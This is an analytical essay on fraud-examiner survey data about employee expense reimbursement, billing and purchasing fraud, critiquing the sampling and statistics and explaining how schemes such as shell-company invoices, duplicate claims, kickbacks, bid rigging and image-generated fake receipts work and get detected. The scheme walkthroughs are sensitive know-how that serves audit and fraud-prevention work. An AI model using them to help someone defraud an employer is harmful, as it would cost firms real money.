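# Expense, billing and purchasing fraud by employees: what surveys of fraud examiners show, and what they suggest about AI agents that spend money

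## What occupational fraud is and how the survey measures it

Occupational fraud is the use of one's job for personal enrichment by deliberately misusing the employer's resources or assets. Examples include a salesman who claims for dinners that never took place, a manager who has the firm pay invoices from a company that exists only on paper, and a buyer who steers contracts to a supplier he secretly part-owns. An employee who enters the wrong amount on an expense form by mistake has not committed fraud. The term also excludes fraud by outsiders, such as a supplier who overbills without an employee's help.

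The best-known figures on occupational fraud come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body in Austin, Texas, which awards the Certified Fraud Examiner credential. Every two years ACFE asks holders of the credential about a fraud they have investigated, and publishes the results as the *Report to the Nations*. The survey is an obvious place to look for a human comparison when judging how risky it is to let an AI system buy and pay on a firm's behalf. But ACFE surveys investigators about their cases and does not ask employers how much fraud they suffered, so the case data cannot be used to calculate how common fraud is.

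Joseph T. Wells, who founded ACFE in 1988, began the series in 1996. In the foreword to ACFE's *2020 Report to the Nations* (2020), its then president, Bruce Dorris, recalled that Wells had seen "a glaring lack of information about occupational fraud" and had realised that ACFE's own members could provide that information. The first edition covered 2,608 cases. ACFE required every fraud examiner to submit one, with no two-year limit on its age. The second edition, in 2002, covered only 663 cases. The report has appeared every two years since the third edition, in 2004. The main study first included cases from outside the United States in 2010, when its title changed from *Nation* to *Nations*. The fourteenth and latest edition, ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories and brings the total to nearly 25,000.

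### The Fraud Tree

ACFE sorts cases with a classification that it calls the Fraud Tree. Slightly shortened, it looks like this:

- Asset misappropriation (stealing or misusing the employer's resources)
  - Cash
    - Theft of cash on hand
    - Theft of cash receipts: skimming (before the money reaches the books), cash larceny (after)
    - Fraudulent disbursements
      - Expense reimbursement schemes: mischaracterised, overstated or fictitious expenses, and multiple reimbursements
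      - Billing schemes: shell companies, non-accomplice vendors, personal purchases
      - Payroll schemes, check and payment tampering, register disbursements
  - Inventory and all other assets: misuse, larceny
- Corruption (misusing influence over a business transaction for gain, against one's duty to the employer)
  - Conflicts of interest: purchasing schemes, sales schemes
  - Bribery: invoice kickbacks, bid rigging
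  - Illegal gratuities
  - Economic extortion
- Financial statement fraud (deliberately misstating the accounts, upwards or downwards)

Expense reimbursement and billing schemes are closely related. In both, an employee gets the firm to pay out money through its ordinary payment routine, with an expense claim in the first and an invoice in the second. Purchasing schemes belong to a separate category. The firm may well receive real goods from a real supplier, and the wrong is the buyer's hidden interest in that supplier.

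A single case can fall under more than one branch of the tree. If a buyer takes a kickback for approving an inflated invoice, the kickback is corruption, and the invoice fits ACFE's definition of a billing scheme. ACFE publishes separate loss figures for expense reimbursement and billing, but only one for corruption as a whole, so there is no separate figure for purchasing schemes.

### How a case gets into the data

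Take an internal auditor at a manufacturing firm who has looked into five employee frauds since the start of 2024. In the summer of 2025 she opens ACFE's online survey, which ran from July to September and which only Certified Fraud Examiners could answer. ACFE asks her to describe the single largest occupational fraud case she investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Her other four cases go no further. The one she picks has to meet four criteria:

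1. The person who committed the fraud worked for the organisation that suffered it.
2. The investigation took place between January 2024 and September 2025.
3. The investigation is complete.
4. She is reasonably sure that she has identified the perpetrator.

She then answers detailed questions about the perpetrator, the employer and the method, without naming either party, and gives the loss in US dollars. The questionnaire for the previous round had 86 questions, according to ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024). ACFE relies solely on what respondents enter, and describes no check of their answers against case files.

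The criteria exclude schemes that nobody noticed and those in which money disappeared but nobody was ever suspected. A large case that was still open in September 2025 could not be included until the next edition, and then only if an examiner remembers it.

For the 2026 edition, ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them, about 23%. It does not explain why it excluded the other 7,874. Some respondents may have had no qualifying case, and others may not have finished the survey. The 2026 edition also does not give the number of examiners invited. For the 2024 edition, ACFE opened the survey to 53,118 examiners, received 7,463 responses and used 1,921, so fewer than 4% of eligible examiners supplied a case that was used. If examiners with dramatic cases are more willing to answer 86 questions, the sample overrepresents such cases, and ACFE mentions no weighting to correct for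 this.

In the 2026 edition, 39% of respondents gave their main occupation as fraud examiner or investigator and 22% as internal auditor. Most (59%) work in-house for one organisation, while 22% work for professional services firms that take on clients' cases and 17% for law enforcement agencies. Respondents have a median of 12 years in the field. Over the previous two years, 41% had investigated five cases or fewer, 17% six to ten, 7% eleven to fifteen, 6% sixteen to twenty, and 29% more than twenty.

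ACFE describes only light cleaning of the data. It drops blank and "don't know" answers to each question, so the number of cases varies from chart to chart. For instance, the regional counts add up to 2,045 cases rather than 2,402, and the 43% reported for the United States and Canada is a share of the smaller number. ACFE leaves out median and average losses for any category with fewer than ten responses. There are also occasional misprints. For banking and financial services, the printed 25th percentile of losses ($115,000) is higher than the printed median ($100,000), which is impossible.

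### Median, quartiles and the trimmed mean

The median loss in the 2026 edition is $104,000, so half of the cases involved a larger loss and half a smaller one. The lower and upper quartiles are $22,000 and $600,000, which means a quarter of the cases involved losses below $22,000 and a quarter involved losses above $600,000.

The mean loss is $1,457,000, fourteen times the median, because very large cases pull it up. One case in five lost at least $1 million, so the mean is larger than the loss in at least four cases out of five.

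ACFE winsorises the losses before calculating that mean, counting every loss in the top 2.5% as equal to the 97.5th percentile and every loss in the bottom 2.5% as equal to the 2.5th. With 2,402 cases, that is about 60 at each end. ACFE does this partly to keep the largest cases from being identifiable. The plain average of the reported losses must be higher than the published one, because lowering the largest losses subtracts far more than raising the smallest ones adds.

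Financial statement fraud also makes the mean harder to interpret. Direct losses from false accounts fall on many parties and are hard to estimate, so ACFE asks for the gross amount of the misstatement and treats that as the loss. Only 6% of cases involve this kind of fraud, but the 101 that ACFE lists have a mean loss of $13.9 million, or about $1.4 billion in total, compared with just over $3.4 billion for the whole study. The comparison is rough because ACFE may have applied its cap separately in each table, but a good part of the headline total seems to be misstated amounts rather than money that left the organizations.

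None of this moves the median much, so ACFE prefers it, calling it the more conservative and probably the more accurate picture of a typical case. That seems right for a firm that wants to know what one ordinary fraud might cost. But the median is the wrong number for adding up losses across many firms, because a minority of very large cases accounts for most of the money.

### Why the shares exceed 100%, and why the counts differ

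ACFE found asset misappropriation in 90% of cases, corruption in 45% and financial statement fraud in 6%. These figures add up to 141% because one case can involve several kinds of fraud, and respondents could tick more than one answer. Asset misappropriation occurred alone in 53% of cases, with corruption in 33%, with financial statement fraud in 1%, and with both in 3%, which together make up the 90%.

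ACFE gives different case counts for the same type of fraud within a single chapter, and it is unclear why. Its chart of asset misappropriation schemes lists 306 expense reimbursement cases, with a median loss of $36,000, while the statistical table at the end of the chapter lists 169, with a median of $35,000. For billing fraud, the chart lists 508 cases and the table 262. The 2024 edition has a similar discrepancy, with 248 expense cases in one place and 127 in the other.

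The methodology does not explain this. Dropping blank and "don't know" answers would explain it if nearly half of the respondents with an expense case had left out the loss. That is very unlikely, because ACFE's regional breakdown includes a loss figure for 2,015 of the 2,045 cases whose region is known.

The medians in the two places are identical for eight of the nine types of asset misappropriation, and differ by only $1,000 for the ninth, expense reimbursement. In the 2024 edition all nine match. Two samples of such different sizes would hardly agree so often by chance, so the median in the chart probably also comes from the smaller group of cases. ACFE may have calculated losses only from cases with a single type of misappropriation, where it could be sure which scheme caused the loss. That would be sensible and is compatible with the counts, but ACFE does not say it did this. Until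 it does, the $36,000 is best read as a median for about 169 expense cases, with the other 137 or so missing for unknown reasons.

### What asking for the largest case does

The survey asks each examiner for their *largest* case, and this is the most consequential feature of its design. The effect is easy to work out if we assume that the losses in an examiner's caseload are independent draws from the same distribution.

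Suppose an examiner has investigated *n* cases, and pick a loss *x* that a fraction *p* of all cases fall below. Her largest case is smaller than *x* only if every one of her cases is smaller, and the probability of that is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, *pⁿ*. The median of the largest case is the point where this probability equals one half:

*pⁿ* = 0.5, so *p* = 0.5^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 5 this gives 0.87, so among examiners with five cases each, the median reported case is at about the 87th percentile of all the cases they investigated.

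| Cases per examiner | Where the median reported case sits among all cases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50th percentile |
| 3 | 79th percentile |
| 5 | 87th percentile |
| 10 | 93rd percentile |
| 20 | 97th percentile |

The quartiles shift in the same way. If every respondent had five cases, the reported lower quartile of $22,000 would be at roughly the 76th percentile of all investigated cases, and the upper quartile of $600,000 at the 94th. About three quarters of the frauds respondents investigated would then have cost less than $22,000, far below the "typical" loss of $104,000.

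Respondents did not all have five cases, but ACFE's breakdown of caseloads allows a better estimate. If each respondent had the fewest cases their band allows (one for "five or fewer", twenty-one for "more than twenty"), the median reported case would still be at about the 89th percentile. With more plausible values for the bands (3, 8, 13, 18 and 30 cases), it would be nearer the 93rd.

The assumption does not hold exactly. ACFE's caseload question covers fraud cases in general, and some of those may be frauds by outsiders or open investigations, which were not eligible for the survey. Examiners also specialise. An auditor at a chain of shops may see only small thefts, so her largest case will be small compared with those of a consultant hired only for major frauds. The percentile therefore describes a case's rank within its examiner's own workload better than its rank among all cases. The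 exact figure is unreliable, but the direction of the effect is hardly in doubt, and the effect is large unless most respondents had only one qualifying case.

Asking examiners for the biggest case they dealt with in two years also affects which kinds of fraud they report. Frauds that tend to be small, such as padded expense claims, will seldom be an examiner's biggest case, so they are probably a larger share of what examiners investigate than of what they report to ACFE. Schemes that ran for years or combined several methods are more likely to be reported.

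### What ACFE says about the limits

ACFE is fairly open about much of this, though the caveats are spread across several editions. In the 2026 edition it says that the data "does not represent the full universe of occupational fraud incidents worldwide", and that the number of cases from an industry does not necessarily show how common fraud is there. ACFE explained why in 2024. It surveys examiners, not organisations, so some findings probably reflect how often different kinds of organisation hire examiners. In 2020 it also said that the number of cases per region largely depends on where its members are.

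Undetected fraud is a separate problem. ACFE's *The Impact of Fraud at U.S. Public Companies Benchmarking Report* (2025), a smaller survey on fraud at listed companies, calls known losses an imperfect measure because some frauds stay hidden, some are discovered but not reported, and the full loss may be impossible to establish even in a known case. The much-quoted estimate that organisations lose 5% of revenue to fraud is the examiners' opinion and does not come from the case data.

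Comparisons between editions need similar care. ACFE compares the 10% of cases that involved corruption in 1996 with the 45% in 2026 and concludes that corruption has risen significantly. But the early editions covered only the United States, where corruption makes up a much smaller share of cases than in most other places. In the 2024 edition, 35% of cases from the United States and Canada involved corruption, against 74% in Southern Asia. Adding other countries must have raised the overall figure, but it can't explain the whole increase, because 35% is still far more than 10%.

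The recent fall in the median loss, from $145,000 in the 2024 edition to $104,000 in 2026, is more surprising. The share of respondents with more than twenty cases rose from 25% to 29%, which by the arithmetic above should have raised the reported median slightly. ACFE attributes the fall to losses resuming their earlier decline after a spike during the COVID-19 pandemic, which fits the sequence of medians. A change in which examiners chose to respond would also fit, and the published data are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

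## Expense reimbursement fraud: how claims are falsified and what they cost

Expense fraud exploits the way firms reimburse employees. An employee pays for something on the firm's behalf and asks for the money back. The accounts department did not see the purchase, so it has to judge from a form, and perhaps a receipt, whether the purchase happened and whether it was for work.

A sales manager might drive to another city to see a client, spending $180 on a hotel for one night and $90 on dinner with the client. She then enters each item on an expense claim with its date, amount and purpose, and attaches the receipts. Her boss approves the claim because he knows about the trip. A clerk in accounts checks that the receipts match the amounts and that the items are within the firm's policy, and the firm repays the sales manager. The Fraud Tree lists four types of expense fraud, and each falsifies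 a different part of such a claim.

### The four types

A mischaracterised expense is a real purchase claimed under a false purpose. U.S. Bank's *5 ways to prevent expense report fraud*, a guide from an issuer of company cards, gives the example of an employee who has dinner with a friend and claims it as business development. Our sales manager might eat with her sister and put down the client's name. The receipt is genuine, the amount is right, and the card statement matches both. A clerk who calls the restaurant will confirm that the meal took place. To expose the claim, someone has to ask the client whether he was there, or compare the date with the manager's calendar and leave records. Few firms will do that for a $90 dinner, and asking a customer is awkward.

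An overstated expense is a real business cost claimed at an inflated amount. U.S. Bank mentions employees who round up their mileage or exaggerate small costs that don't require a receipt. The manager drove 212 miles and claims 260. Her boss's approval is little protection, since he knows she made the trip but probably doesn't know the distance. If the firm requires receipts only for expenses of $25 or more, she can claim $24 for an $11 taxi ride. The firm can check the mileage on a map. A single taxi fare is much harder to disprove, although a year of fares at $23 and $24 would look odd next to colleagues' claims. Above the threshold she would have to alter a receipt, and the firm could find the true amount by asking for her card statement.

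A fictitious expense is a cost the employee did not bear. The manager claims for a second client dinner that never happened and attaches a forged receipt. Her boss sees a plausible item from a trip he remembers, and the clerk sees a receipt for the right amount. Only a record outside her control will expose the claim, such as the card account or the restaurant's till data. In another version, an employee buys something, claims for it, and later returns it for a refund. This needs no forgery, because the receipt and the card charge are both genuine. If she used her own card, the refund goes to an account the firm never sees, whereas a refund to a company card appears on the firm's statement. This is a good argument for company cards, even though the bank recommending them also issues them.

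Multiple reimbursement means claiming one real expense more than once. An employee might submit the same bill in January and again in March, or submit a hotel's invoice one month and the card slip the next. Either claim would pass review on its own, because the expense was real, for work, and correctly stated, so the firm has to compare claims with each other. A search for the same date, merchant and amount catches exact repeats but misses a bill claimed once with the tip and once without. If the search covers only one employee's claims at a time, it also misses two colleagues who each claim the full cost of a shared dinner.

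Honest employees make some of the same false claims by accident, such as when they guess at mileage or forget that they have already claimed for a hotel. One duplicate is therefore weak evidence of fraud, and an investigator who wants to show intent has to look for a pattern across months or years of claims.

ACFE publishes a single loss figure for all four types together, so its data don't show which type costs firms the most.

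### Forged receipts and image generators

Image generators can produce a picture of a receipt from a written description. This makes it easier to claim fictitious expenses, or overstated ones for which the firm wants proof, because the employee no longer needs to find a blank receipt or edit a scan. It matters less when an employee mischaracterises a dinner or claims a hotel bill twice, since the receipt is already genuine. Each forgery can have its own merchant, date and layout, so a search for reused documents finds nothing. But an image generator can't add a payment to the card statement or a booking to the hotel's records.

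How often employees do this is much harder to establish, and the survey of fraud examiners is of little help. ACFE asks examiners how the perpetrator hid the fraud, and their answers show no sign of a surge in forged documents. Perpetrators created fraudulent electronic documents in 28% of cases in the 2026 edition, compared with 31% in ACFE's 2024 edition, 28% in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022* (2022) and 26% in ACFE's *Report to the Nations* for 2020. They created fraudulent physical documents in 39%, 41%, 39% and 40% of cases in the same four editions.

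I would not read much into that, however.

These shares cover every kind of occupational fraud, and the published categories don't separate documents made with AI from those made in an ordinary image editor. Many of the cases also began years ago. Half of the expense schemes had lasted at least 18 months when they were discovered. An 18-month scheme discovered in September 2025, the last month the survey covers, would have begun in about March 2024. Many of the forged receipts must be older than that, so AI-made receipts could have become more common recently even though the figures are flat.

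A count from a company that sells receipt-checking software would need caution for different reasons. The company can count the documents its software flags as AI-made, but a flagged document isn't necessarily fraudulent. An employee may have recreated a lost receipt for a real expense, which probably breaks the firm's rules but costs it nothing. The software will also miss the best forgeries, and customers may have bought it because they already suspected a problem. The seller also benefits from an alarming number. An auditor with nothing to sell could provide better evidence by taking a random sample of paid claims and confirming each one with the merchant or card issuer.

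### What an expense scheme costs

The 2026 edition includes 306 expense reimbursement cases, 13% of the total. Their median loss is $36,000 (roughly $1,900 a month), about a third of the median for all cases. Among the nine types of asset misappropriation, only register disbursements (false refunds and voided sales at a till) and theft of cash on hand have lower median losses.

In ACFE's more detailed loss table, which covers 169 of these cases, the median loss is $35,000, the quartiles are $10,000 and $100,000, and the mean is $113,000. If that mean held for all 306 cases, they would total about $35 million. That is 1% of the $3.4 billion in the whole study, so expense fraud accounts for very little of the money, even though it is common among the reported cases.

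The mean is a little over three times the median, which is a small gap by the standards of this survey:

| Scheme | Median | Upper quartile | Mean | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register disbursements | $14,000 | $51,000 | $38,000 | 2.7 |
| Expense reimbursements | $35,000 | $100,000 | $113,000 | 3.2 |
| Payroll | $63,000 | $230,000 | $284,000 | 4.5 |
| Check and payment tampering | $114,000 | $557,000 | $861,000 | 7.6 |
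| Billing | $90,000 | $371,000 | $694,000 | 7.7 |
| Theft of noncash assets | $75,000 | $312,000 | $702,000 | 9.4 |
| Cash larceny | $45,000 | $252,000 | $485,000 | 10.8 |
| Corruption | $150,000 | $800,000 | $1,972,000 | 13.1 |
| Skimming | $45,000 | $200,000 | $638,000 | 14.2 |
| Cash on hand | $20,000 | $104,000 | $286,000 | 14.3 |

The explanation lies in the largest cases, and the quartiles are enough to estimate how large those were. The cheapest quarter of expense cases lost at most $10,000 each, the next quarter at most $35,000, and the next at most $100,000. Together they can contribute no more than this to the mean:

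($10,000 + $35,000 + $100,000) ÷ 4 = $36,250

The other $76,750 has to come from the most expensive quarter of cases, so the average loss in those cases was at least 4 × $76,750 = $307,000. The same calculation for billing schemes gives at least $2.3 million.

This is probably because dinners and flights have a plausible price range. A claim far above that range attracts attention, so an employee who wants to steal a lot through expenses has to submit many claims. An invoice for consulting or building work, by contrast, can be for almost any amount.

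### The "average loss" of $251,000

U.S. Bank's guide puts the average loss from an expense reimbursement scheme at $251,000, citing the 2024 edition. This matches the mean in ACFE's loss table for that year, which is based on 127 cases. The same row gives a median of $50,000 and an upper quartile of $150,000, so at least three quarters of the cases involved losses far below the mean. By the arithmetic above, losses in the most expensive quarter, about 32 cases, must have averaged about $800,000 and made up most of the total.

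The guide later combines this mean with the median duration, stating that the average loss is $251,000 and that a scheme generally lasts 18 months. Dividing the loss by the duration gives about $14,000 a month, five times ACFE's own figure of $2,800. The guide also states that expense fraud goes unnoticed because individual claims are often small, which is hard to reconcile with losses that large.

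A mean that depends on a few dozen cases is also unstable. Between the 2024 and 2026 editions, the mean fell by 55%, from $251,000 to $113,000, while the median in the same tables fell by 30%. A firm that based its budget for expense controls on the 2024 mean would have had to halve its estimate two years later, quite possibly with no change in employees' behavior.

### Where examiners report it

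Expense fraud appears in 19% of the about 460 reported cases at organisations with fewer than 100 employees, and in 10% of the about 1,650 at larger ones. The gap is too wide to be due to chance, but because these are shares of reported cases, they don't show that employees of small firms are more likely to cheat on their expenses.

Weaker checks may be part of the reason. Only 41% of the small organisations had management review, against 79% of the larger ones. But cases at small organisations also tend to involve more kinds of fraud at once. The shares of all eleven schemes in ACFE's chart add up to 189% for small organisations and 134% for larger ones, or about 1.9 schemes per case against 1.3. Expense fraud makes up 10% of all the schemes recorded at small organisations and 7.5% at larger ones, so the gap is much narrower when we count schemes instead of cases. The overlap between schemes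 makes sense if one person in a small office handles the invoices, the payroll and her own expenses, and steals through all of them.

Expense fraud occurred in 29% of the 198 cases in which the main perpetrator worked in executive or upper management, compared with 13% of those in sales and 5% in customer service. The executives' cases involved an average of about 2.3 schemes each, and two thirds included corruption, so false expense claims were probably often a sideline to a larger fraud. The person who checks an executive's claims may well report to that executive, which probably makes false claims less likely to be challenged.

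Education has the highest share of any industry, at 28%. That is about 23 of 82 cases, so the true share could be anywhere from 18% to 38% from sampling error alone. Food service and hospitality (25%) and religious, charitable and social services (24%) are too close to education for the ranking to mean much. Banking and financial services is clearly lower, at 7% of 437 cases.

Each examiner reported only their largest case, which could explain some of this difference. Education has the lowest median loss of any industry in the study, $30,000, so a $36,000 expense scheme could easily be a university examiner's largest case. At a bank, where the median is $100,000, the examiner would more often have a larger fraud to report instead. Bank employees might therefore pad their expenses as often as university staff do.

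### Has it changed since 2018?

ACFE's *Report to the Nations* for 2018 put expense fraud at 14% of cases, with a median loss of $31,000. The later editions give similar figures:

| Edition | Expense cases | Share of all cases | Median loss, expense fraud | Median loss, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | not given | 14% | $31,000 | $130,000 |
| 2020 | 310 | 14% | $33,000 | $125,000 |
| 2022 | 232 | 11% | $40,000 | $117,000 |
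| 2024 | 248 | 13% | $50,000 | $145,000 |
| 2026 | 306 | 13% | $36,000 | $104,000 |

The share of cases involving expense reimbursement fraud fell from 14% in 2020 to 11% in 2022, partly because of how ACFE calculated it. The 2020 edition counts 310 such cases out of 2,504, which is 12.4%, but its printed percentages imply a total of about 2,150, presumably because some respondents left the question blank. From 2022 onwards, the printed shares match the full number of cases. Using the full number for every edition since 2020, the shares are 12.4%, 11.0%, 12.9% and 12.7%. Each has a sampling error of about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points either way, so there is no visible trend.

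The median loss rose to $50,000 in 2024 and then fell. ACFE listed expense reimbursement among the schemes that caused larger losses during the pandemic. That may be right, but the samples are too small to confirm it. For the 169 cases in the 2026 edition, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about the 42nd to the 58th percentile of the sample, or roughly $25,000 to $48,000 when interpolated between the published quartiles. For the 127 cases in 2024, the interval is roughly $23,000 to $72,000, which contains the whole 2026 range. The real uncertainty is larger because these intervals treat the cases as a random sample, which they are not.

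Many examiners also seem to have given round numbers in 2024, since five of the nine types of asset misappropriation in that edition have a median loss of exactly $50,000. When losses cluster this way, a few different cases can move the median from one round number to the next. Over the whole period, the expense median rose from $31,000 to $36,000 before adjusting for eight years of inflation, and nothing in the data suggests that the typical reported scheme has become more expensive.

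## Billing and purchasing schemes: false invoices, kickbacks and hidden interests

An employee who pads an expense claim gets the money directly from the firm. In a billing or purchasing scheme, the firm pays a real or invented supplier, and the employee profits from that payment.

Most firms guard such payments with a three-way match. When a furniture maker orders 5,000 hinges, for example, its buyer sends a purchase order with the quantity and price, the warehouse records what arrives, and the supplier sends an invoice. A clerk in accounts pays only if all three documents agree. A billing scheme usually gets a false document past this check or exploits a payment that the check doesn't cover. A corrupt buyer may not need a false document at all, because the match doesn't check whether the firm chose the right supplier or got a fair price.

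### Three kinds of billing scheme

ACFE's *2002 Report to the Nation on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2002) defines a billing scheme as one in which an employee gets the firm to pay by submitting invoices for fictitious goods or services, inflated invoices, or invoices for personal purchases. The Fraud Tree divides these schemes into shell companies, non-accomplice vendors and personal purchases.

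A shell company exists only on paper. A facilities manager might register one under a bland name, open a bank account for it, and ask the accounts department to add it to the list of approved suppliers. Each month he submits its invoice for $4,800 of "site inspections" and approves it himself, because his limit is $5,000. This brings in $57,600 a year. He bills for a service because no warehouse clerk has to confirm delivery. The usual three-way match of purchase order, delivery receipt and invoice then includes only the order and the invoice, and he controls both. The scheme can be detected through the company, which has no other customers and whose address or bank account may match one in the payroll records.

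ACFE's *Report to the Nation* (1996) summarises two cases. The accounts payable supervisor at an oil and gas refiner with 5,000 employees set up a company, approved its fake invoices and took $639,000. At another large firm, the director of taxation and a partner at one of the firm's auditors had the firm pay a shell company $1 million in bogus bills over three years, or about $28,000 a month. The director's wife controlled the shell company, so a search for suppliers registered to employees would have missed it.

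A non-accomplice vendor is a genuine supplier that knows nothing about the fraud. A clerk in accounts might pay a cleaning company's $8,400 invoice twice, then phone to apologise for the mistake and ask the company to refund the second payment to a bank account she controls. In the firm's books, the second payment looks like another month's cleaning, provided she gave it a new invoice number. She could also submit a forged invoice on the cleaning company's letterhead with her own bank details. An established supplier attracts less suspicion than a new one, but it also keeps records, and the refund will stand out if someone at the firm asks the cleaning company for a statement of account.

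In a personal purchase scheme, an employee has the company buy real goods from a real supplier, then keeps them. For example, an IT manager orders eleven laptops for a team of ten and gives the extra one to his daughter. The order, delivery record and invoice all agree, so only someone who counts the laptops will notice.

The Fraud Tree has no branch for company cards, but using one for private purchases fits ACFE's definition of a billing scheme, under personal purchases. If an employee buys a television on a company card, the card issuer bills the firm, and the firm pays directly for a private purchase. If she instead buys the television with her own money and claims it back as office equipment, she has committed expense reimbursement fraud.

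An executive in the 1996 edition of ACFE's report charged a $5,000 mountain bike to his company as "construction equipment". His fraud was discovered when he tried to claim expenses for a trip to a biking convention, which he called a "management seminar". A government employee used her official credit card for personal purchases in an emergency, saw that nobody noticed, and charged another $4,500.

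Card misuse probably turns up under both headings. Many firms make cardholders file an expense report to explain each charge, and an examiner thinking of the false report may tick expense reimbursement. ACFE publishes no separate figure for card misuse.

### What billing schemes cost

The 2026 edition includes 508 billing cases, 21% of the total. Among asset misappropriations, only theft of noncash assets is more common. The median loss is $90,000, two and a half times that of expense fraud. The lower and upper quartiles, based on 262 of the cases, are $20,000 and $371,000. If the mean of $694,000 held for all 508 cases, their losses would total about $350 million, roughly a tenth of all losses in the study and ten times the equivalent figure for expense fraud.

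Some of the money counted as billing losses may have been taken through other schemes. ACFE's *2004 Report to the Nation on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* says that when a case involved several schemes, ACFE could not determine how much was lost to each. The 2026 edition doesn't describe a way to divide the loss either. A buyer who takes $400,000 through kickbacks and $10,000 through false invoices could therefore appear in the billing figures as a $410,000 case.

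Billing fraud appears in 28% of cases at organisations with fewer than 100 employees and 18% at larger ones. As with expense fraud, most of this gap arises because cases at small organisations involve more schemes at once. Billing makes up a similar share of all the schemes examiners recorded, about 15% at small organisations and 13% at larger ones.

The perpetrator's job seems to matter more. Examiners found billing fraud in 33% of cases where the main perpetrator worked in finance, 32% in executive or upper management, and 30% in accounting, compared with 13% in customer service. People in the first three departments can often approve or pay invoices, while customer service staff usually can't, although they may have access to customers' money.

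### When every document is in order

ACFE's figures for corruption (45% of cases, with a median loss of $150,000 and quartiles of $30,000 and $800,000) include frauds unrelated to purchasing, such as a salesman's secret interest in a customer. ACFE doesn't give separate figures for purchasing schemes, kickbacks and bid rigging, so they can only be compared by how they work.

In a purchasing scheme, the furniture maker's buyer might secretly own half of a company that sells hinges. Her company charges $2.30 a hinge, while other suppliers charge $2.00. She orders 50,000 a year, so the furniture maker pays $115,000 instead of $100,000. The order, the delivery record and the invoice all agree on 50,000 hinges at $2.30, and the hinges are good, so the clerk has no reason to refuse payment. The $15,000 loss doesn't appear in the accounts. Someone has to get quotes from other suppliers to find it,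 and also find out who owns the hinge company to prove fraud.

In an invoice kickback, the buyer has no stake in the supplier. An independent supplier charges $2.30 a hinge and pays her 10 cents of that for sending it the business. She collects $5,000 a year, and the supplier keeps $10,000 more than it would have earned at the usual price. The firm's paperwork looks the same as before, and a search of the company register won't reveal the scheme. The firm's books don't record the bribe, so the proof has to come from her bank account, the supplier's records or someone who reports it.

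Bid rigging defeats competitive tenders, which are supposed to prevent overcharging by letting cheaper suppliers win. Suppose the furniture maker invites sealed bids for a new roof, and two builders bid $412,000 and $420,000. The buyer passes these figures to a third builder, who would have bid $380,000 but now bids $405,000. He wins, the firm pays $25,000 too much, and the file contains three sealed bids with the contract going to the lowest. The buyer could also write the specification so that only one builder can meet it, or divide the job into contracts too small to need a tender.

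It is sometimes unclear whether the firm has lost anything. ACFE's first edition lists four features of occupational fraud, one of which is that it costs the employer assets, revenue or reserves. A buyer who secretly owns a supplier that charges the market price is hard to classify by that standard, because she has breached her duty to the firm but the firm has paid what it would have paid anyway.

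When a kickback causes a loss, its size depends on what the employer would have paid without the bribe. One buyer in the 1996 edition convinced his superiors that business supplies from three vendors were better than anything else on the market. The vendors had paid him $250,000 in kickbacks. ACFE does not say how much the firm overpaid, but it was probably more than $250,000, because the vendors would hardly have paid so much without expecting to earn it back. An examiner who can trace the bribes but not the overcharge may record the bribes as the loss, so reported corruption losses could well be too low.

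### A $2.8 million case

In another case from the 1996 edition, a purchasing manager at a manufacturing company and one of his employees conspired with a supplier. The supplier billed the manufacturer for products it never delivered, and the manager and his employee approved the invoices. The manufacturer paid $2.8 million, which the three of them split evenly.

A three-way match of order, delivery record and invoice protects a firm only if the people who provide those documents don't collude. Here the supplier provided the invoices, and the two insiders were well placed to provide the orders and delivery records, though ACFE's short summary doesn't mention either. It also doesn't say how long the scheme ran or how it ended. Because the products were missing, anyone outside the group who compared the invoices with the stock could have found the gap.

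A manager at another organization avoided this problem by working with a consultant, since advice leaves no inventory to count. The manager suggested that the consultant add occasional fictitious bills to his regular ones, then approved them, and the two shared $300,000.

The $2.8 million case is both a billing scheme and corruption, and this overlap is common. ACFE (2006) reports that 89.4% of its corruption cases also involved asset misappropriation. In the 2026 edition, the proportion is about 80% (45% of all cases involved corruption, and 36% involved both).

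In most corruption cases that examiners report, the buyer was disloyal and something else was also missing or false. Corruption with clean paperwork may be more common than the survey suggests, because a scheme with real goods and accurate invoices gives an auditor much less to find and is less likely to be reported.

### What purchasing staff do

ACFE's closest figures on purchasing come from its breakdown of cases by the perpetrator's department. In 118 cases, 6% of the total, the main perpetrator worked in purchasing. The median loss in these cases was $120,000, and the middle half of losses fell between $36,000 and $500,000. Examiners found corruption in 83% of them, the highest share among the eight departments ACFE covers in this detail. Executive and upper management was second with 66%. Billing fraud occurred in 30% of the purchasing cases, theft of noncash assets in 23%, and expense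 fraud in 11%.

The median loss of $120,000 is lower than the $150,000 for corruption in general, but the sample is too small to show that buyers' frauds cause smaller losses. Interpolating between the published quartiles gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly $90,000 to $260,000.

The purchasing department is an imperfect stand-in for purchasing schemes. Its corruption cases include kickbacks, bid rigging and hidden interests, in unknown proportions. Counting only that department also leaves out people elsewhere who influence purchases, such as an executive who tells the buyer which builder to hire. Purchasing staff account for about 97 corruption cases, only about one in ten of those where ACFE knows the perpetrator's department. Executives account for about 131 and operations staff for about 117. Some of these must have involved purchases too, but ACFE doesn't say how many.

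The figures are therefore better evidence of what dishonest buyers do than of how common corruption is in purchasing. They also can't show that buyers are unusually dishonest, because ACFE doesn't know how many people work in purchasing.

### Do accomplices make a fraud larger?

About half of the cases in the 2026 edition involved more than one perpetrator, and losses rise steeply with the number of people:

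| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Lower quartile | Median loss | Upper quartile | Median divided by number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $12,000 | $55,000 | $250,000 | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $35,000 | $125,000 | $580,000 | $62,500 |
| Three or more | 31% | $65,000 | $324,000 | $1,600,000 | $108,000 at most |

Corruption is especially likely to involve more than one perpetrator, as it did in 62% of cases. A kickback requires someone else to pay it, but a buyer who owns the supplier can act alone, which may partly explain why the figure isn't higher. Some examiners may also have counted only the people they could identify.

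The accomplices were most often other employees (48%), followed by vendors (29%) and customers (11%). The median loss was $200,000 when the accomplices were other employees and higher when they were vendors or customers.

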